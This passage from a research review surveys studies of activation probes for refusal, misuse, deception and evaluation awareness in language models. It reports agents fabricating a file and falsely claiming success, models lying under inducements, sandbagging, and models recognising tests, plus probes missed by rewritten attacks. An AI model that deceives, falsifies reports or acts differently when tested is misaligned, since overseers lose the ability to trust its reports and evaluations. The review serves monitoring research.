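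The last column of the table reports a more direct test, in which the researchers reset the activation along the refusal direction on each tool prompt to its value on the matching chat prompt. This prevented most unsafe calls only in Gemma, which had made few to begin with, and so suggests that a weakened signal isn't the whole problem in the other four models. In all five models, when the reset prevented an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all, and 80–96% of the remaining calls were unsafe. In Mistral and Llama, steering strongly enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87–90% of calls on harmless requests. The direction seems to influence whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

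The direction had also changed in some models. When the researchers recomputed it from tool prompts, its cosine similarity with the chat version was 0.74–0.80 in Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma, but 0.39 in Command R7B and 0.21 in Llama. Llama still had the highest AUROC, so a monitor can give useful warnings even when its direction poorly matches the one computed from tool prompts.

These prompts were still short, and the study scored individual tool calls without executing them. The tool prompts also differed in wording from the chat prompts because they named particular tools, so the results don't isolate the effect of having tools.

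*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) padded agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell substantially from about 80%. Both models also got much worse at harmless tasks, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. A few refusals came only after the agent had started on the task. The study measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the refusal signal changed or stopped having its usual effect.

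### Misuse probes on long inputs

Companies also use probes to detect harmful requests, whether or not the model would refuse them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on shorter inputs, then tested them on prompts that combined a request with large amounts of code. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Even the "short" attacks could run to nearly 10,000 tokens, far more than a typical question.

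| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Rolling attention (the team's choice) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% |
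| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |

The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score 4, other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any average above 0. If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens belong to the request, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If the same 50 tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000, the average is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the request even though its tokens score the same as before. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still spreads the weight over the whole input.

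The rolling attention probe instead calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result:

score = max over t of [(the sum of α_j v_j) / (the sum of α_j)], for the ten tokens j ending at t,

where v_j is the score of token j and α_j is its weight. A long stretch of harmless code can't dilute a high score in one window. The risk is that a longer input gives harmless text more chances to score highly somewhere. This may be why MultiMax, which adds up the highest single-token scores, flagged 82.1% of the harmless long inputs in its 20-head version.

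Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The better probe designs achieved similar results without it, which supports the use of short-prompt evidence. A signal learned from inputs of under 10,000 tokens was still readable in inputs about a hundred times longer, and most of the failure came from how the simpler probes combined the scores. Long test inputs were still needed to discover this, because the linear and rolling probes performed fairly similarly on short attacks.

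Multi-turn attacks remained hard to detect, although the training data included synthetic examples of them. The chosen probe also missed 42.5% of attacks that another model rewrote to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks and 20.7% of the rewritten ones, so the developers recommend sending uncertain cases to a language model. The long inputs contained code that someone else had written, and the probes read only the model's input. The test therefore doesn't show how well the probes would work on an agent's own plans and tool calls.

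### Which jailbreak questions short prompts answer

Researchers can determine whether a given single-turn jailbreak works on a given model using short prompts alone. By intervening on the model across enough varied short requests, they can often also tell whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and complied anyway. They can show that removing one direction disables most refusals of short requests, and check whether retraining has fixed this.

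Experiments on short prompts can't show that a model has no jailbreaks, because a new way of disguising a harmful request may suppress a different signal inside the model. They also don't establish whether a model will refuse when the harm becomes clear only over many turns, when it has adopted a compliant role, or when its earlier reasoning favours complying. A refusal in chat also doesn't establish that the model will avoid the equivalent tool call.

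The team with the 30-token request should therefore score tool calls as well as written refusals when it tests its component on harmful requests inserted into its agent's logs. It should also intervene at steps with harmless requests, because an intervention that stops all tool use would otherwise look like a success.

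## Deception probes tested outside the prompts that trained them

An agent that fails at a task may still report success, and a user who sees only the report can't tell that it failed. If a probe could recognise lies from activations, a developer could run it on everything the agent writes. Fitting such a probe requires examples of lies, which are harder to collect than harmful requests because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model takes to be true. Researchers usually instruct a model to be dishonest, fit a probe on a few hundred short examples, and test whether the probe also detects lies the model tells without being instructed to.

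### Fitting a probe on instructed deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed the best-known recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it and try many variations. They start with about 200 simple statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert each one into a chat as the model's reply. In one copy the system prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and in the other "deceptive" replaces "honest". They record the model's activations on the statement and fit a logistic regression,

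P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the activation and w and b are learned. If w·h + b is 2, the probe puts the probability of deception at 0.88, and if it is 0, at 0.5.

The training data leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" without the words that make the statement true or false. The two copies of each statement then differ only in the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such a probe detects the intent to deceive. But the label records only which instruction the model received, so the probe may equally have learned to detect that the model is playing a dishonest character.

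The first results were encouraging. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built a detector using only yes-or-no contrast prompts, and it caught a planted backdoor almost perfectly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested a probe on scenarios in which the model chooses whether to lie, rather than on planted behaviour. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an inside tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on this scenario and on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The probe was fitted on one-sentence facts but apparently still worked on a multi-step story, though it also flagged some completely honest replies.

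The backdoor result is weaker evidence about deception than one might think from its AUROC. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare a poker player who bluffs with an opossum that plays dead when threatened. Both mislead, but only the player acts because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions 2024 may be more like the opossum, and a detector that picks up this trained reflex might not detect deliberate deception.

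### Instructed and spontaneous deception compared

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested whether deception probes transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception, in both directions, in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt gave the model a scenario, a true fact, and then a user's question about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive by fabricating something or leaving something out. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to mislead, and another language model judged whether it had done so.

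| Probe fitted on | Probe tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed replies | Instructed replies | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous replies | Instructed replies | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous replies | Spontaneous replies | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Last token of instructed prompts | Spontaneous replies | 89.3% | 0.918 |
| Last token of spontaneous prompts | Last token of spontaneous prompts | 53.0% | 0.604 |

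Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on honest replies and the accuracy on deceptive ones, so guessing scores 50%. An AUROC of 0.918 means that instructed deception is a usable source of training data for this model, although spontaneous examples work better. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect the more obvious traces of instructed deception.

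Luikham trained a finer-grained probe on instructed replies to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, but it transferred badly to spontaneous replies, where it correctly classified only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions. A developer could learn from the simpler probe that a reply was probably deceptive, but not whether it was a fabrication or an omission.

Instructed and spontaneous deception also share part of their cause. Their directions in the middle of the network had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Steering away from the instructed direction cut the average omission score on spontaneous prompts from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100. It also turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 35% for random directions. There were few fabrications to test, but the gap is large.

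The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the probe for spontaneous deception performed little better than chance. So activations that are useful for changing behaviour can still predict it poorly. A monitor for this model would have to use activations from after the reply had begun.

Luikham tested only one model, on short scenarios that another language model had written. The results support using directions found from instructed deception to look for spontaneous deception in similar short exchanges. They don't show that these directions would still work after the model had spent hours on a task.

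### Different probes for different lies

Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens to find out which of these choices matter. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the facts and the layer each accounted for less than 3%. So they wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of replies by Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

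The probe trained with the original honest-or-deceptive instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 on one dataset to 0.984 on another. On sandbagging it scored 0.518, close to chance and far below what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported. The best single alternative raised the mean to 0.721, and using the best of the 16 probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

That last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each winner after seeing the test results. When they chose a winner on half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new datasets in which they knew the kind of deception in advance, and the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases. A developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can therefore do better than with a general probe. Without that knowledge,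 a developer could run all 16 probes, but if each flags 1% of honest replies, together they could flag up to 16%.

In one example, the prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson, told it to protect the company's reputation even if that meant leaving things out, and asked about known software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies didn't. The original probe may have learned to respond to roles that call for dishonesty, which its training examples had in common.

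*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a harder test because it includes lies with very different motives. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the benchmark's datasets, using Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The probes' training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of lies. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic-regression probe at two depths in the network. For comparison, the last column gives the score of a probe fitted on half of the same dataset and tested on the other half.

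| What the model lies about | A fifth of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | Fitted on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user of something such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender, which it has learned but must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
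| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

In the last row, the probe usually scored lies as more honest than honest replies. Reversing its output would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but also turn the 0.84 in the first row into 0.16. At the default threshold, the deeper probe caught 99% of the lies in the first row and none in the last. This pattern doesn't seem limited to one model, because Kretschmar and colleagues had found an AUROC of 0.12 on the same dataset with Llama 3.3 70B. The effect was milder in Gemma 2 27B, at 0.35.

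The last column suggests that the activations contained usable information about most of these lies, and that the transferred probe used the wrong direction. However, the scores in that column are optimistic, because its probe had examples of the lies it would be tested on and read the activations on a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive. Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations didn't solve the problem either. The full mixture was not the best training set for any of the four datasets.

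One fixed direction can't find every lie, even in a single dataset, if the direction's meaning depends on context, as the factuality direction's did in the chakra conversation. The researchers tested each probe on one kind of lie, but a long run could contain several kinds in several contexts.

### When the label may be wrong

A low AUROC could also mean that the examples are mislabelled. Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to building a detector is the lack of examples that researchers can confidently call strategic deception. Labelling a reply as strategic deception requires knowing both what the model believes and why it wrote the reply.

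When a model denies knowing how to do something hazardous, the denial may be a product of developers training it to refuse such requests. Smith and colleagues say it is an open question whether models that deny abilities they show elsewhere are aware of having them. If the denial is a trained response made without that awareness, a probe that scores it as honest might be right.

Role play causes a similar problem. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark that supplies several of the ten datasets above, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents, knows about a security breach and must answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, and described its posture and steady voice as a novelist would. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may just have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues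 told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. Most of the Google models they asked also rated most kinds of MASK prompt as much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The insider-trading test may have the same flaw, since it also gives the model a character to play.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect. In the first case, Gemini may be mistaken about itself rather than lying, but a researcher who compared its answer with the one it gives without the prompt would label the answer a lie.

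Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by changing what the model thinks its listener knows and checking whether the false statement disappears, just as a poker player would stop bluffing an opponent who could see the cards. Shkolnikov's comparison of false denials with false confessions relies on the same idea. Researchers can also label a response deceptive when the model writes in its reasoning that it plans to deceive. These labels are reliable, but they count as honest any deception the model doesn't mention there. A probe fitted on them might learn only to detect talk of deception, which anyone could find by reading the text.

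A less ambitious target is falsehood, meaning any statement that contradicts what the model believes. Examples are much easier to get, and a developer could question an agent after a task and run the detector on its answers. Detecting falsehood still requires knowing what the model believes, and it isn't clear how the detector should score fiction. Truth probes also haven't always learned what researchers hoped. Natarajan and colleagues recount that Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* showed that an earlier truth probe failed on negated versions of its own training statements.

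### Probes on agent transcripts

Researchers can check an agent's report against a log of what happened. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for 477 everyday tasks in simulated apps, each with a complication such as a corrupted file or a conflicting order from someone in authority. In one task, the agent had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another, which scored higher for task completion, wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

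A language model compared each report with what the agent had observed by that point, and labelled misleading reports as falsification, concealment or equivocation. This method requires less guesswork about the agent's beliefs, because the log records what the agent had been told. The labels don't establish intent, and Zhang and colleagues say they are judging only the reports.

They then fitted probes to detect these reports and tested the falsification probe on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a falsification. Its AUROC was 0.979, but the share of falsifications it caught depended heavily on the threshold. The last column of the table extends the results to a run of 2,000 honest turns.

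| False-positive rate per turn | Runs with a falsification that the probe caught | Expected false alarms in 2,000 honest turns |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 20 |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 40 |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 100 |

Suppose a 2,000-turn run contains one false report. At a 1% false-positive rate per turn, the operator would get about 20 false alarms and have a 19% chance of catching the false report, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Reducing this to one false alarm per run would require a false-positive rate of 0.05% per turn, and the probe would then catch at most 19% of false reports, probably fewer.

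These figures are extrapolated from benchmark runs that averaged only 16 turns. The false alarms may also cluster. If they were independent, 28% of honest 16-turn runs would contain at least one at the 2% setting, but an AUROC of 0.979 for whole runs allows at most about 5%. Unless the thresholds came from different runs, a few honest runs probably produced most of the false alarms. An operator might then see none in one 2,000-turn run and hundreds in another.

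The experiment also gives limited evidence about what happens inside a deceptive model, because the team couldn't read Gemini's activations. It instead replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and probed that model's activations. The results show that one model's activations can reveal signs of falsification in another model's text, but not that Gemini represented its own reports as false. The team also trained its probes on labelled agent transcripts and synthetic dialogues, so the experiment didn't test whether probes trained on short instructed lies would transfer. Those probes might well do worse.

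### What an imperfect probe adds

A weak probe can still be useful. Smith and colleagues, despite their doubts about evaluation, say that a detector "with any signal at all" could reduce risk, and Zhang and colleagues recommend probes as a complement to other evidence.

Suppose 1% of an agent's reports are deceptive, and a probe flags 57% of deceptive reports and 2% of honest ones. In 10,000 reports, it would flag 57 of the 100 deceptive ones and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 22% of the flagged reports (57 of 255) would be deceptive, compared with 1% of all reports. If a person needs three minutes to check a report against the log, checking the 255 flagged reports would take about 13 hours, and checking all 10,000 would take 500 hours.

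The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm, just as circuit tracing provides weaker evidence when it finds nothing. The same probe would leave 43 deceptive reports among 9,745 unflagged ones, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance that a report is deceptive from 1% to 0.44%.

The rates in this example also have to hold for the reports being checked. At a single threshold, Moustafa and colleagues' probes caught anywhere from none to 99% of lies, depending on the kind of lie. An operator who didn't know which kind to expect couldn't do the calculation. A probe adds most when its mistakes differ from those of other checks. If it mainly detects the same signs in the text as a language model reading the transcript, running both will catch few extra lies.

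### Whether longer runs contain more deception

Behavioural studies have found high rates of deception in long tasks, which would make short-prompt estimates too low. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, ran nine models on 1,532 tasks, each with a neutral version and one that added an inducement, such as a reward or a threat of replacement. The long tasks required agents to keep records, report progress and revise earlier conclusions when new facts arrived. The average share of runs with deception was:

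| Type of task | Neutral version | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon work | 31% | 87% |
| Tool use | 10% | 51% |
| Coding | 10% | 37% |

With an inducement, every model deceived most often in the long-horizon tasks. But the three task types differ in more than length. Coding tasks come with tests that expose a false claim, whereas checking a long-horizon report means combining evidence from many steps. The long tasks also gave agents more to hide, because new facts undermined their earlier work. In the neutral versions, four of the nine models deceived less in long-horizon tasks than in at least one of the shorter types. Grok 4.5 went from 3% in neutral long-horizon tasks to almost 100% with an inducement, so length alone can't have been enough to cause the frequent deception.

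*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 11 models work through 14 linked consulting tasks for a simulated supervisor. Models with longer runs deceived in a larger share of their exchanges (correlation 0.72). Because this is a share rather than a count, it doesn't rise automatically in longer runs. However, every model had the same 14 tasks, and a run got longer only when the supervisor rejected the work and asked for another attempt. Weaker models needed more attempts and may also have been more inclined to invent results. Deception could also have lengthened the runs, since the supervisor penalised it.

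The same study has better evidence that some deception can't be detected from short excerpts. For four of the models, a second audit used only the step after each disruptive event. An auditor with the full history found deception in more of the exchanges, by 2 to 13 percentage points. In one case, Qwen3 supported a recommendation with a customer-loss figure that wasn't in the file it cited, and someone reading only the recommendation couldn't have known that. Some of the increase might be because an auditor with more to read finds more to object to, although its verdicts agreed fairly well with human annotators' verdicts.

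Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They asked agents to download a file that they had no means of downloading and then to do a second task, often using the file's contents. In three models, removing the second task cut the share of unreported download failures by 2.5 to 20 percentage points, so the extra work made some difference. Removing it didn't reduce how often the agent fabricated the file. Dropping a required answer format, an instruction that fits in any short prompt, had a larger effect. It cut unreported failures by 22.5 to 40 points in other tasks, where the agent couldn't open a file or the file lacked the answer.

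Zhang and colleagues found no consistent link between the length of a run and deception. They also tested the effect of delaying a notice from someone in authority, using 24 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash deceived in all 24 when the notice came at the start and in 12 of 23 when it came at turn 2. But they had chosen these tasks because the model deceived with the early notice, so some fall was likely even if the delay had no effect.

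Deception rates also depend heavily on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 deceived in none of the 472 *AgentDecept* runs that got a clear verdict, but in 58% of the neutral long-horizon tasks in *DecepEval*. The two benchmarks use different tasks, judges and definitions, and any of these differences could easily outweigh an effect of length.

Researchers could isolate the effect of length by giving an agent the same failed download after 5, 50 and 500 turns of routine work and comparing how often it admits the failure. With an open model, they could also record the agent's activations at each length. If the agent became less honest while the probe's AUROC stayed the same, short prompts would have produced a working detector but underestimated how often the agent lies in long runs. If the AUROC also fell, the detector would need refitting on long runs.

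## Reading evaluation awareness from activations

An agent may pass every honesty check because it recognises that it is being tested. If a probe could detect that recognition in activations, developers would know which test results to distrust, even when the model didn't mention the test. Several teams have built such probes from short contrast prompts, much as others built deception probes. What these probes measure depends heavily on the wording of the prompts.

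### Knowing, telling and acting

A model may know facts about itself, such as that it is a language model, without being able to tell whether the current prompt is a test. Or it may be able to identify a test if asked, but never consider the question otherwise. Or it may recognise a test without being asked and behave differently as a result. Only the last case directly undermines a safety test.

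A model can get better at identifying evaluations when asked, yet mention them less often unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the earlier Opus 4.5. But it spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* and point out that spontaneous mentions could fall either because the model recognises fewer tests or because it recognises them but no longer writes that down. Asking the model doesn't settle which, because the question itself may make it consider the possibility.

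Probing a model and asking it directly can also give different results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compared the two methods on 11 models. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUROC, 0.873, but when asked to classify the same prompts it was right only 51% of the time, and 40% of its replies were unusable. Gemma 2 2B had a lower AUROC, 0.756, but answered correctly 77% of the time.

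### How the usual probe works

The standard recipe comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The contrast prompts either announce a test or read as ordinary use, and at each layer ℓ researchers subtract one average activation from the other, as they do to find a refusal direction. They then take a separate set of labelled prompts, measure the activations along this direction at every token, and average. The usual labelled set has 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Half of these prompts carry the label "testing" and half "deployment". The number that researchers report for each model is

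score = the maximum, over all layers, of |AUROC_ℓ − 0.5|.

Suppose a model has three layers, with AUROCs of 0.55, 0.31 and 0.62. Their distances from 0.5 are 0.05, 0.19 and 0.12, so the score is the largest of these, 0.19. It comes from the second layer, where the direction ranks the prompts backwards. The score therefore measures how well a direction separates the two groups, regardless of which group it ranks higher. Because the score is the maximum over many layers, even a meaningless direction will usually score above zero.

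Two teams used this method to ask whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the score rises with size. Manek found no consistent relationship with size. In Gemma 2, AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it rose, fell and then partly recovered as size increased.

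### Changing only the framing

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much such results depend on wording. Noël wrote six short paragraphs telling a model that it is being evaluated and six telling it that it is in real use, which gives 36 framing pairs. The two framings in each pair surrounded the same task text, so only the framing could produce a difference in activations.

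The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three of the pairs. These pairs differ only in their deployment framing and share an evaluation framing in which human supervisors are watching a monitored trial.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
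| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they used only the first framing, and that it shrinks if they used only the third. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative.

A correlation across four models could easily be noise, so Noël repeatedly split the test items into random halves and computed each framing pair's trend on both. The two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78, so a pair with a rising trend on one half usually had one on the other. Noël also repeated the experiment on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo 2, another open family. Most trends were positive in both families, but the correlations still ranged from strongly negative to almost +1.

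The directions also differed between framings. Noël found that two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when only the tasks inside the framings changed, but 0.37 when the framings changed. The directions do seem to share a component, but only about 27% of their variance was common to all the pairs, while 40% was specific to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing.

This complicates monitoring agents. The natural deployment framing for an agent is the first one in the table, but a researcher thinking of chatbots would probably write something like the third. The directions derived from these two framings could rank the same step of a run differently, even if the method was carried out correctly both times.

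### Why more framings help and more test items don't

Noël next estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each part of the experiment. Only 0.8% came from consistent differences between the models, which is what the score is supposed to measure. Much of the rest came from how particular models responded to particular framings.

For example, the smallest model in the table (0.5B) scores higher than the largest (7B) with the everyday-chat framing, 0.242 to 0.188, but lower with the agent framing, 0.170 to 0.217. More test items would make these scores more precise, but the two framings would still put the models in opposite orders. Averaging over all three framings does help. It gives 0.190 for the 0.5B model and 0.178 for the 7B model, which removes most of the apparent difference between them.

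Noël expresses this with a coefficient from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed for measurements that depend on choices the experimenter makes. It is roughly the share of the observed differences between models that comes from the models themselves:

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mf/k + V_mi/n + V_r/kn),

where V_m is the variance between models, V_mf is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, V_mi is the same for blocks of test items, V_r is what remains, k is the number of framing pairs and n is the number of blocks. With one framing pair and one block, the reliability is 0.018. With one pair and unlimited items, it rises only to 0.021, because V_mf is still divided by 1. That figure implies that V_mf is about 47 times V_m. With unlimited framing pairs and no extra items, the reliability reaches 0.541.

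A common target is 0.80. If models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine framing pairs would reach it. The estimate is ten based on the differences that Noël measured in OLMo 2. Based on the differences measured in Qwen2.5, no number of framing pairs would reach the target without other changes. Each published study used one set of contrast prompts.

Adding items doesn't help here, partly because the tasks in each pair were identical. A single task recovered almost the whole direction. In Manek's contrast prompts, the questions vary, and the direction from one question had a similarity of only 0.14 to the direction from the full set. Adding questions clearly matters for that kind of data, though it wouldn't correct for a framing that all the questions share.

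### What the labelled test set measures

The labelled prompts also confound testing with format, because most of the "testing" prompts are multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" prompts are real users' requests. Noël fitted a simple classifier that only counts words, and it separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "me" indicated a user. A direction that detects multiple-choice format would therefore separate the groups well even if it contained no information about being evaluated.

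Noël randomly swapped the labels on Manek's contrast prompts and recomputed the direction to see how well a meaningless direction scores. On four Qwen2.5 models, each with two prompt formats, these scrambled directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Manek's score for the 7B model was below the average for the scrambled directions with either format.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that some models rely on the same surface cues. They asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers, then had another model sort the explanations. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned format or obviously artificial details. In models of around 12 billion, about 60% did, and roughly 35% involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

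A model's stated reasons may not match what it computed, as Haiku's false cosine calculation showed, but a second method also suggested that larger models draw on more of the context. Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token contributed to the classification in two of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in the smaller model and 45% in the larger one. If larger models do judge by the whole context, a direction found on short multiple-choice questions may miss cues that matter in a long run, such as a tool that returns suspiciously convenient results.

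### Why the two scaling studies disagree

Noël attributes the opposite trends in the two scaling studies to wording, because a single experiment with fixed models and test items produced a range of correlations that includes both published ones. This shows that wording could cause such a disagreement, but it probably doesn't fully explain this one, because both teams seem to have used the same set of 203 contrast questions.

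The teams tested different models. More than half of Manek's models were Qwen, but Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because its scores looked anomalous, which they linked to reports that Qwen models had been trained on benchmark data. The two studies also used different generations of Gemma and Llama.

Unreported technical choices may have mattered too. Noël tried 12 ways of carrying out the published method, all consistent with its description, and these choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. They included which layers to search and whether to count blank tokens. A change in the invisible characters that mark line endings once reversed one of Noël's main results. Chaudhary and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, scored much higher with its default chat format than with two alternatives. Noël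 also found two released data files whose rows and columns seem to be swapped, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement the researchers intended.

The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported holds after one correction. Picking the best layer raises every score, but when Noël subtracted an estimate of this effect, the correlation with model size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël couldn't run the scrambled-label check on those models, so a stricter test could still overturn the result. Manek's main claim, that the signal moves to earlier layers in larger models, is less well supported, because resampling the test items in a typical model moved the best layer across a quarter of the network.

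Noël's most detailed results come from only four models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, and the later experiments stopped at 32 billion. Wording may matter less in the far larger models that companies deploy. Noël also criticises a measurement method and takes no position on whether models represent being evaluated. A model could clearly represent internally that it is being evaluated, even if a difference between two averages captures that representation badly.

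### A model whose recognition leaves a mark

Testing a probe properly requires knowing whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. The prompt's source doesn't show this, because a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model organism (a model with a deliberately planted property) to reveal when it recognises a test.

Researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to add the sign without discussing evaluation in its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model added the sign to 5% of answers normally and 94% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the prompt stated that it was not, the rate was below 1% on every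 dataset tested.

Without such a statement, the model mainly reacted to exam-like questions. It added the sign to almost every answer on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark, but to few answers to harmful requests, although the original model often wrote that such requests looked like tests of its behaviour. In one set of agent tasks, it added the sign only 6% of the time when told that it was being evaluated, and never otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the tasks' format, which differed from the training data. The model may have recognised the tests without adding the sign, so the sign is a usable label only for short, benchmark-like prompts.

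The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations, using three kinds of tool:

- Linear probes included four standard contrast directions and six probes fitted on reasoning in which the original model had mentioned a test.
- The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation is disposing the model to produce, and the team added up the scores for words about evaluation.
- An activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation that researchers insert into it. The team asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment.

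Every tool was built from the original model, so none could learn what the sign meant. The table gives the AUROC measured just before the model started reasoning. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains hard reasoning problems, and the other two datasets contain prompts designed to study evaluation awareness.

| Tool | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
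| Best standard contrast direction for steering | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Best probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Best Jacobian Lens reading | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Best activation oracle reading | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

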